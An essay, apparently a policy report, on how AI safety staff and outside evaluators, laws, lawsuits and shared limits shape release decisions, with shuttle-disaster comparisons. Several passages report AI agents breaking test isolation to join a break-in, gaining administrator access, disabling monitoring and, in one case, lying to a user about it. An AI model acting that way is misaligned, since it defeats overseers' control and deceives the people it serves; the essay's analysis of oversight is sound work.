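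Robinson also admitted that resigning from OpenAI in protest had become "something of a cliché". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, though for different reasons. Each new resignation may add evidence of a problem but surprise people less. Robinson still got an essay in The Atlantic and an interview on NPR, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), in which he said that OpenAI's culture was broken.

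Robinson's resignation drew attention, but it ended his influence on future launches. Twelve launches in three and a half years is about one every three and a half months. Suppose someone in his position could stay for another 12 launches and win a useful change in a quarter of them. Resigning would then have to do more good than those three changes to be the better choice. If they expected to win nothing by staying, even a few days of publicity would be better. Robinson's essay suggests that he had lost confidence in what he could change from inside, but outsiders can't tell whether he was right.

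A threat to resign could in principle combine exit and voice, because the employee keeps her job if leadership agrees. But leadership must believe her, and she must be willing to leave if it refuses. If she stays after a refusal, her next threat will be much less convincing.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked together on the readability of models' reasoning before joining OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni led a widely read 2025 paper on the subject, which Wang co-authored. At OpenAI, Korbak became METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni also took part in it. All three had recently expressed alarm publicly. Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

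On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak. The Journal reported that OpenAI suspected the three of passing information about its model designs to an outside researcher.

That researcher was Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. He had drafted his own proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help examine the records of the break-in, so Korbak and Balesni both had work reasons to talk to him. Korbak says he did so over OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says he removed company secrets from a version of his own proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to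 discuss it.

In September, OpenAI's security staff summoned the researchers and wanted to look at their own phones. Some of the three, it turned out, had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out.

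*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collects the explanations the researchers say they heard. OpenAI has publicly addressed only parts of those explanations.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unapproved channels and used disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation | It hadn't approved Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals |
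| Balesni | He used disappearing messages | He told his managers what he was doing and removed sensitive details before sharing documents | The same as for Korbak |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

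On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. They denied sharing confidential information or being the source of The Information's story, which they argued had damaged their own work on an agreement between companies. Korbak said OpenAI had given him its reason only verbally, and the three told the Journal they had never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled.

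They made three requests in their letter and did not ask for their jobs back. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and to let staff raise concerns and work with outside safety organisations under clear rules.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). They wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the company had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They agreed that the whole industry needed to ensure that its models' behaviour could still be monitored. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct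 but gave no details.

Balesni rejects that explanation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

The public still doesn't know what the further breach was, who gave The Information its story, or whether OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal the same way. It also isn't clear what OpenAI objected to in Wang's case if her access to the email account wasn't the problem. The three mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo but said OpenAI had never raised this with them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

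OpenAI's account is plausible. When secrets about a company's most valuable product reach the press, the company will look for the source, and people who often talk to outside researchers are obvious people to question. Disappearing messages would make it harder to check what they had shared. Korbak had criticised OpenAI openly while he worked there, so the company evidently tolerated some dissent. Employers often keep the reasons for a dismissal private, partly because disclosing them could harm the former employee or lead to a lawsuit.

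But OpenAI has asked the public to trust a finding that nobody outside the company can check. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and the three were central to work that could have limited OpenAI's choice of model designs. thezvi says most outside commenters believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history. That history justifies suspicion, but it isn't evidence of what the three did.

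The firings may have had a cause other than deliberate retaliation or a serious leak. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni, who partly hoped the cause was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". A leak investigation can affect safety staff most even if nobody wants to punish them, because their work requires more contact with outsiders than most jobs at the company.

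### What the dismissals changed

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that staff won't tell auditors what is really happening. Korbak and Wang have an interest in showing that their dismissal did damage, but the fear they describe is reasonable because employees don't know which conduct OpenAI punished.

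Unclear rules can discourage people from contacting outside evaluators even if nobody else is dismissed. Suppose a safety researcher has $2 million in shares that she would lose if OpenAI dismissed her. If she thinks a call to an outside evaluator carries a 0.1% risk of dismissal, the expected cost of the call is $2,000. If the October dismissals raise her estimate to 2%, the expected cost is $40,000. She may not make the call, even if OpenAI would have been happy for her to.

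The dismissals didn't silence everyone. Less than eight weeks later, more than two dozen people spoke to Axios, though they did so anonymously and some may not have worked at either company. If employees become afraid to have authorised conversations with evaluators and speak secretly to journalists instead, OpenAI could get more leaks and less useful advice.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it hasn't done so. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's November pilot for outside researchers includes METR and three other organisations, though the company can still withhold some material. METR has also hired Greenblatt. OpenAI has therefore kept at least part of its promise on outside auditors, but this is weak evidence that its own staff feel free to be candid with them.

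OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems while working. In one, Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. These incidents support the researchers' argument that monitoring is fragile, but they don't help settle why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

thezvi points out that OpenAI would publicly support open debate whether or not it meant to allow it, so staff need evidence that would be costly to fake. Clear written rules for contact with outsiders would be a start, since they would make a dismissal for permitted conduct easier to challenge. A finding from the Safety and Security Committee on whether the dismissals were justified would be better evidence still, as long as the committee could see the full investigation. OpenAI's public reply to the letter came from research leaders who stood by the decision.

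### What employees can legally say

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade any mention of its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, thought Leike had apparently accepted the same penalty when he explained his resignation.

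Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to employees' shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It dropped the non-disparagement terms and released most former employees from them. After that, people who left OpenAI risked much less by criticizing it. Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements and stopped doing so in 2024. In its 2025 policy, it promised that non-disparagement terms wouldn't prevent anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

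Confidentiality duties still apply after an employee leaves. Robinson was free to call OpenAI's culture broken, but not to publish its latest test results. Departing staff can therefore share opinions much more easily than the evidence outsiders would need to check them. This may be one reason resignation letters usually describe a company's culture and seldom the details of a particular release.

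Whistleblower laws make exceptions to these duties. Traditional ones mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, but a dangerous release may be legal. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) partly fills this gap. Since January 2026, it has protected employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The law covers an employee's report if she has reasonable cause to believe either that her company has violated the law itself, for instance by breaking the company's published safety framework, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

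| Whom the employee tells | Does SB 53 protect a report that meets its conditions? |
|---|---|
| A manager with authority over her | Yes |
| A covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem | Yes |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| An external evaluator such as METR | No, unless another law or an agreement applies |
| A journalist or the public | No, unless another law applies |

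Companies may not enforce a contract that prevents a protected report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning can therefore reach the board without going through the executive who wants to launch. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized annual summaries of employees' reports, which should give the first official evidence of how often people use this protection.

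Many release disputes would still fall outside the law. An evaluator who asks for another week because a test was inconclusive may not have evidence of a specific and substantial danger. She is more likely to be protected if the company has promised in its framework to run that test, so vague frameworks weaken the protection for staff. The law doesn't cover contractors, although companies use them for some testing.

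If Korbak, Wang or Balesni brought a claim under SB 53, they would have to show that they had made a protected report and that it contributed to their dismissal. Their internal warnings about less readable models might count as protected reports, but a general proposal for the industry might not. If they showed both, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A court case could force the company to produce the evidence it has kept private.

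Protection elsewhere is less settled. The European Union's whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, proposed to protect people, including contractors, who report AI security weaknesses or dangers to public safety. Even with a strong law, an employee may win compensation or get her job back, but by then the company will probably have released the model she was worried about.

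## How do evaluators, laws and rivals outside the company change the bargain?

Someone outside the company can strengthen the safety team by taking options away from leadership. If a product manager asks an evaluator to skip a test and she objects only because she thinks the company should run it, he can offer her something in return for agreeing, but neither of them can trade the test away if a law or contract requires it.

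The political scientist Robert Putnam analysed a similar situation in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He called treaty negotiation a two-level game because a government must also win approval for the treaty at home. A negotiator whose parliament will accept very little can often get better terms abroad, as long as some deal is still acceptable to everyone. Putnam also argued that foreign pressure at the 1978 Bonn economic summit changed German and American policy because people inside each government already wanted the change.

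If leadership would accept a delay of up to ten days and the safety team would settle for three, they could agree on anything from three to ten days. If a contract gives an outside evaluator seven days with the final model, the range narrows to seven to ten days, and the safety team does better without having to argue. But if the contract required 14 days, leadership would probably break or renegotiate it. An outside constraint helps the team most when it rules out short delays but is still acceptable to leadership.

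### What an outside investigation can find

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best recent example of what outsiders can establish. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI's test was supposed to isolate them from one another. It also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. A board member might discount such findings if they came from a safety team that wanted more staff, but METR had much less to gain from them.

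The investigation also had serious limits. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators at first had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back, bringing the total to six days. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If each investigator had read one a minute for eight hours a day, the three would have read 8,640 in six days, or about 12% of the total.

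The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigation could establish the broad course of the attack, but it was less likely to catch anything the investigators hadn't thought to look for.

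Outside evaluators also need freedom to publish. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, with access to the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had asked for any changes.

### The embedded evaluators

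On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments. The principles give a company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

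OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire, on these terms:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main access | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
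| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Versions of the model from that run, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | Unclear; the two sides are still negotiating a second assessment | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results, safety-case documents and approved staff | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
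| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inner workings of models | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

These are better publication terms than METR had in June, at least for Apollo, since OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove material merely because it is unfavourable. But thezvi quotes a further condition, that Apollo may publish a problem it learns of from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

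Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test before a launch. If there is a log of all tests, Apollo can check it and publish the finding. If the only evidence is her memory of a meeting, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report, though it can't hide that it declined to confirm something. The rule protects the company against false rumours, but what the engineer knows reaches the public most easily when she has documents to support it.

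Critics say this falls well short of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly retreating from it.

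OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Starting with a pilot is reasonable, since employees don't see everything either and a leak could seriously harm the company. But Altman's earlier promise had no such limits. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed. METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

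thezvi, who welcomes the agreements as a first step, makes a more important objection for release decisions. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor might discover that a monitor misses deceptive behaviour but never learn that someone had warned leadership about it. The second Transluce assessment would come closer, because OpenAI plans to explain how test results inform its release decisions.

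The payments and relationships behind an assessment matter too. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its work for OpenAI's own researchers looks more like a consultant's than an auditor's. A safety team may find a consultant more useful day to day, but leadership has less to fear from a consultant than from an auditor.

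The assessors can still help OpenAI's safety staff in ordinary arguments with leadership. If Apollo finds that a monitor misses a kind of deception, a safety researcher who has been asking for a better monitor can cite an independent result, and leadership knows that some version of it will be published. The assessors may also help with work she has no time to do. But none of the announced terms lets an assessor delay a launch. Launches are only a few months apart, so OpenAI could complete one before Apollo finishes its assessment.

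### What the laws require

The four sets of rules that matter most here require companies to assess risks, write down their procedures and tell somebody about them, but none lets safety staff block a release.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for such models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A company that signs the safety chapter must keep a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. It must also bring in independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

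The code comes closest to giving safety staff a say. Signatories must clearly assign responsibility for risk, give enough resources to the people responsible, and encourage a culture in which staff can challenge decisions about risk. An evaluator could cite these commitments if leadership refused to hear her, but they would help her much less if leadership listened and launched anyway.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Leadership can still rewrite a rule that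 is delaying a model, but if the change to the framework is material, the company must publish the new version and justify it within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The legislature's original version would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have given a worried evaluator a much stronger argument in a launch meeting, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than both laws by requiring independent audits, which could check whether a company keeps its promises.

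A law that holds a company to its own safety commitments gives the company a reason to commit to less. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports an early dispute over such a law. A watchdog alleges that OpenAI broke California's new law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denies. Whoever is right, a lawyer who has been through such a dispute will probably check the next draft of the company's safety framework for sentences that could cause legal trouble. The safety team then has to defend each precise commitment to the company's lawyers, even if product managers don't object to it.

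### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, so the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a rule written for AI.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control but deliberately removed safeguards during those tests. He claims that the company broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California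 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the figure doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the claims.

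Pusateri's first argument doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, since other companies' accidents don't change what OpenAI promised. His second is stronger, because OpenAI published much of what is known about these incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that OpenAI promised in September to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". But companies have sometimes disclosed incidents only after independent researchers discovered them, so the state has some reason to ask for the full list.

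The state wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities would together pay at most $400,000, a trivial amount for a company of this size. The total could be much higher if the court instead counted the people OpenAI allegedly misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

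A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the safety team more than any fine would. Most of the complaint is about tests that take place long before launch. If a judge required a secure environment and constant monitoring for such tests, a safety engineer who wanted to stop an unmonitored experiment could say that the court order prohibits it. Until then, the suit gives OpenAI's leaders a reason to fix their testing before a judge looks at it.

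In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a California court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite alleged incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. An order that bound all five companies would give each less reason to worry that it would lose customers to the others by being cautious. But that is a lot to ask of one state court, and the groups have yet to prove their case.

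### When the government asks for a delay

The US government can affect a release faster than a court can. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. In the summer of 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then released in stages. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that the request followed a similar directive that made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos later returned on a limited basis, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress".

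A safety team may like the result of such a request from officials, but it doesn't control what they ask for. If officials worry about hacking while the team worries about deception, the team may get a staged release that doesn't address its own concern. The team gains more leverage when leadership has to satisfy officials with evidence, because the team produces that evidence. For example, if a release needs a cabinet secretary's approval, it can't go ahead until the team has run the tests the secretary wants to see.

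Investors disliked the uncertainty. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that building is hard "when there's a moving target". The complaint is fair, and safety staff have the same problem, because they can't prepare tests months ahead for standards that officials haven't announced.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, which limits its use as a standard. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. The accord may therefore have helped bring assessors into OpenAI, or it may have given the company a weaker promise to keep than the one Altman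 had made two weeks earlier.

### Why the company that waits alone pays most

In the earlier example, a 14-day delay cost the company $140 million. Suppose $100 million of that is business that goes to rivals, and the other $40 million is purchases customers would have made during those days. If every rival waits for the same 14 days, the company loses only the $40 million.

The company would bear $1 billion of the harm from an accident. If it waits alone, the delay is worthwhile for it only if it lowers the probability of the accident by more than 14 percentage points. If everyone waits, the threshold falls to 4 points. With the same evidence and the same executives, a safety team that estimates a 5-point reduction would lose the argument if the company had to wait alone and win it if everyone waited.

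Several AI leaders have proposed shared limits for roughly this reason. In September 2026 Amodei set out three steps: embedded evaluators, then coordination between companies on the pace of progress, then cooperation between countries. Pachocki's warning about scaling at full speed came the same month. By November OpenAI's leaders had proposed their agreed limit, which a company could pass only with adequate safeguards.

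At present, the safety team often has to ask leadership for time. The OpenAI proposal would make the team's position much stronger, because the company couldn't pass the limit without the team's evidence. A good safety team would then help the company move faster than competitors with worse evidence, and product managers might start to ask for bigger safety budgets.

But whoever measured the limit would also gain influence. If the limit used perplexity, the pretraining staff would produce the number, and the safety team would become important only once it was high enough. Siméon Campos, whom Axios also interviewed, warned that AI labs could game benchmarks to get around regulation. A perplexity limit would give labs a worrying incentive to prize engineers who can make a model more capable without changing its score.

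Each company would also be tempted to cheat, because one that launched while the others waited would win the customers they gave up. A shared limit therefore needs someone who can check what happens inside each company. Embedded evaluators could do this only if they had enough access to notice a training run nobody had told them about, and the four assessments at OpenAI are too narrow for that.

### The case against shared limits

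The most common objection is that Chinese developers wouldn't take part. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the United States would deviate from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Axios cites two security evaluations from before OpenAI released Astra that found Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models in cybersecurity. It also reports that use of open Chinese models has surged, partly because they are cheap.

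If Chinese models are equally capable, an American delay keeps a useful tool from defenders and stops few attackers. This argument against delay is much weaker for dangers that come from the company's own model, such as agents that escape during a test. A Chinese competitor's progress doesn't make OpenAI's sandbox safer, and fixing the sandbox may take days or weeks. Competition from China is therefore a strong reason to avoid a long slowdown by American companies alone, but only a weak reason to avoid a short delay to fix a known fault.

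Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. That condition is consistent with the arithmetic above, but it would let a single company prevent the pause by refusing to join. Google has signed the White House accord, which calls for much less than a pause.

An agreement between competitors to hold back products might also break antitrust law, since customers normally benefit when companies race to offer something better. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that constant leapfrogging between the labs has driven AI's rapid progress. Companies could reduce the legal risk by asking the government to set the limits, but they would have to accept limits they might not like.

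OpenAI's leaders have argued for wide access. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an earlier post in which Altman and Pachocki wrote that a safer future is one where "power is broadly distributed". They compared AI safety to road safety, where seat belts and better roads protected people without stopping them from driving. The comparison supports releasing a model once its safeguards work, but it doesn't help much in deciding when they work well enough. It also fits poorly when AI is tested on other people's systems without permission, since this rarely happens with cars.

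### When outside pressure makes people quieter

Outside pressure can also weaken a safety team, because lawyers look for written warnings that leadership ignored. In a separate suit over harm to ChatGPT's users, for example, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. If an objection might become evidence, leadership has a reason to take it seriously, but also a reason to prefer that nobody writes it down.

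Suppose an evaluator thinks a test is inadequate and a better one would cost $2 million. If she objects in a memo and the company ignores it, the expected cost of later lawsuits rises by $5 million, so leadership would rather pay for the test. But if a manager can persuade her to raise the matter in conversation instead, the company avoids both costs. The legal threat therefore helps her only if she can put her objection on record without her manager's consent.

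Companies have subtler ways to limit what ends up in writing. They can have lawyers run a review, which may keep parts of it confidential in court, or they can send test results to fewer people. It also becomes riskier to tell a safety researcher about an unreleased model if they might speak to METR, a regulator or a journalist. The October dismissals have probably made this worse.

Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state wants far more material from OpenAI than it has received. A company that expects such demands could put more in writing, to show it acted responsibly, or less, to have less to hand over. A careful record can be a good defence, particularly if it shows that leadership considered an objection and gave a sensible reason for rejecting it. Deleting records that a court may want is itself dangerous. The evidence that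 legal demands discourage companies from keeping written records is still mostly an argument from incentives, supported by the concerns of a few former employees, so it's hard to say how strong the effect is.

Compulsory records are the most promising remedy. If the law requires a risk assessment for every release, leadership has to write one, and leaving out a known objection may make it misleading. Requiring every assessment to include any dissent from the people who ran the tests would protect an evaluator better than a general right to speak up, because her manager would have to break the rule to keep her objection out. Staff might still soften what they write if they expected the public to read it, so the law would need something like the confidential full record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

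## What do other industries show about internal safety vetoes?

A safety veto works only if the people who hold it are willing to use it. In January 1986, NASA managers said they wouldn't launch the space shuttle *Challenger* against a contractor's advice. The contractor's engineers advised against launching, but the contractor's managers overruled them within hours. David Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, but the history of flight includes failed vetoes as well as rules worth copying.

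### *Challenger* and the burden of proof

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets, and rubber O-rings sealed their joints. The forecast for launch time on 28 January was about 26°F, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly and let hot gas escape.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony from people on the telephone conference held on the evening of 27 January. On the call, engineer Roger Boisjoly said that on the 53°F flight, gas had got past an O-ring and left grease as black as coal. Someone replied that this had also happened at 75°F. When others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get better data since October. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching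 below 53°F.

George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, complained that a new temperature rule on the eve of the launch might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching, but a senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided that Thiokol would recommend launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

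Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show NASA it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his staff couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the joints had held, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. An evaluator who has to prove that an AI model will cause a disaster has a similar problem, because even a very dangerous model will be harmless in most conversations.

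The engineers could have made a stronger case with the data they had. The commission later compared all the earlier flights, including those without damage. All four flights with O-rings colder than 65°F had damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, a pattern that strong would appear by chance less than one time in 200. This comparison would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight, though it wouldn't have proved that *Challenger* would be lost.

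The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said NASA's comments hadn't made much difference to him. Whatever the managers' reasons, the engineers had no way to use Thiokol's veto because it belonged to the managers.

The engineers' objections also didn't reach the people in charge of the launch. NASA's booster managers considered the matter resolved, so they didn't mention it to the shuttle programme's director or to the launch director, Gene Thomas. Thomas testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

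The sociologist Diane Vaughan came to a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Over several years, engineers and managers had seen O-ring damage, watched the shuttle return safely and accepted a little more damage the next time. She called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers' argument that night was weak by the standards they and the managers shared. NASA officials gave a similar explanation in 1986, when they said the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

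*Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The two readings lead to different remedies. If the commission is right, NASA needed a way for the engineers to reach Thomas. But Thomas might have found their argument as weak as Mulloy did, and if Vaughan is right, NASA needed to question the damage years earlier. Thomas's testimony supports the commission's reading, but he gave it after the disaster, when it was easy to believe he would have stopped the launch.

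### *Columbia* and independence from the project

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in February 2003. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch, and the damaged wing failed when the shuttle returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a much stronger safety organisation than the one criticised after *Challenger*, but it found that engineers again had to prove something was unsafe before managers would act.

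The board recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported. According to Spaceflight Now, only this authority would grant waivers from technical standards. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

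Each of these powers corresponds to a failure before the *Challenger* accident. Mulloy had imposed a formal restriction on launches because of the O-rings and then waived it for six flights in a row. The programme's director testified that the booster project hadn't classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports reached him. A project can go ahead without overruling a safety team if it can waive its own rules and decide what to report.

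NASA created an Independent Technical Authority, along with an engineering and safety centre that could do its own tests. According to SpaceRef, the outside group that checked NASA's progress in 2005 thought the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. NASA later replaced the authority with a broader system. Under this system, engineering and safety officials report through a separate chain of command from project managers and can appeal a decision up to the head of the agency.

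A dispute in June 2006 tested this independence. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted "no-go" on launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might still break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue. The two officials put their dissent in writing but didn't appeal, because they agreed that foam mainly endangered the vehicle, not the crew. *Discovery* flew safely in July.

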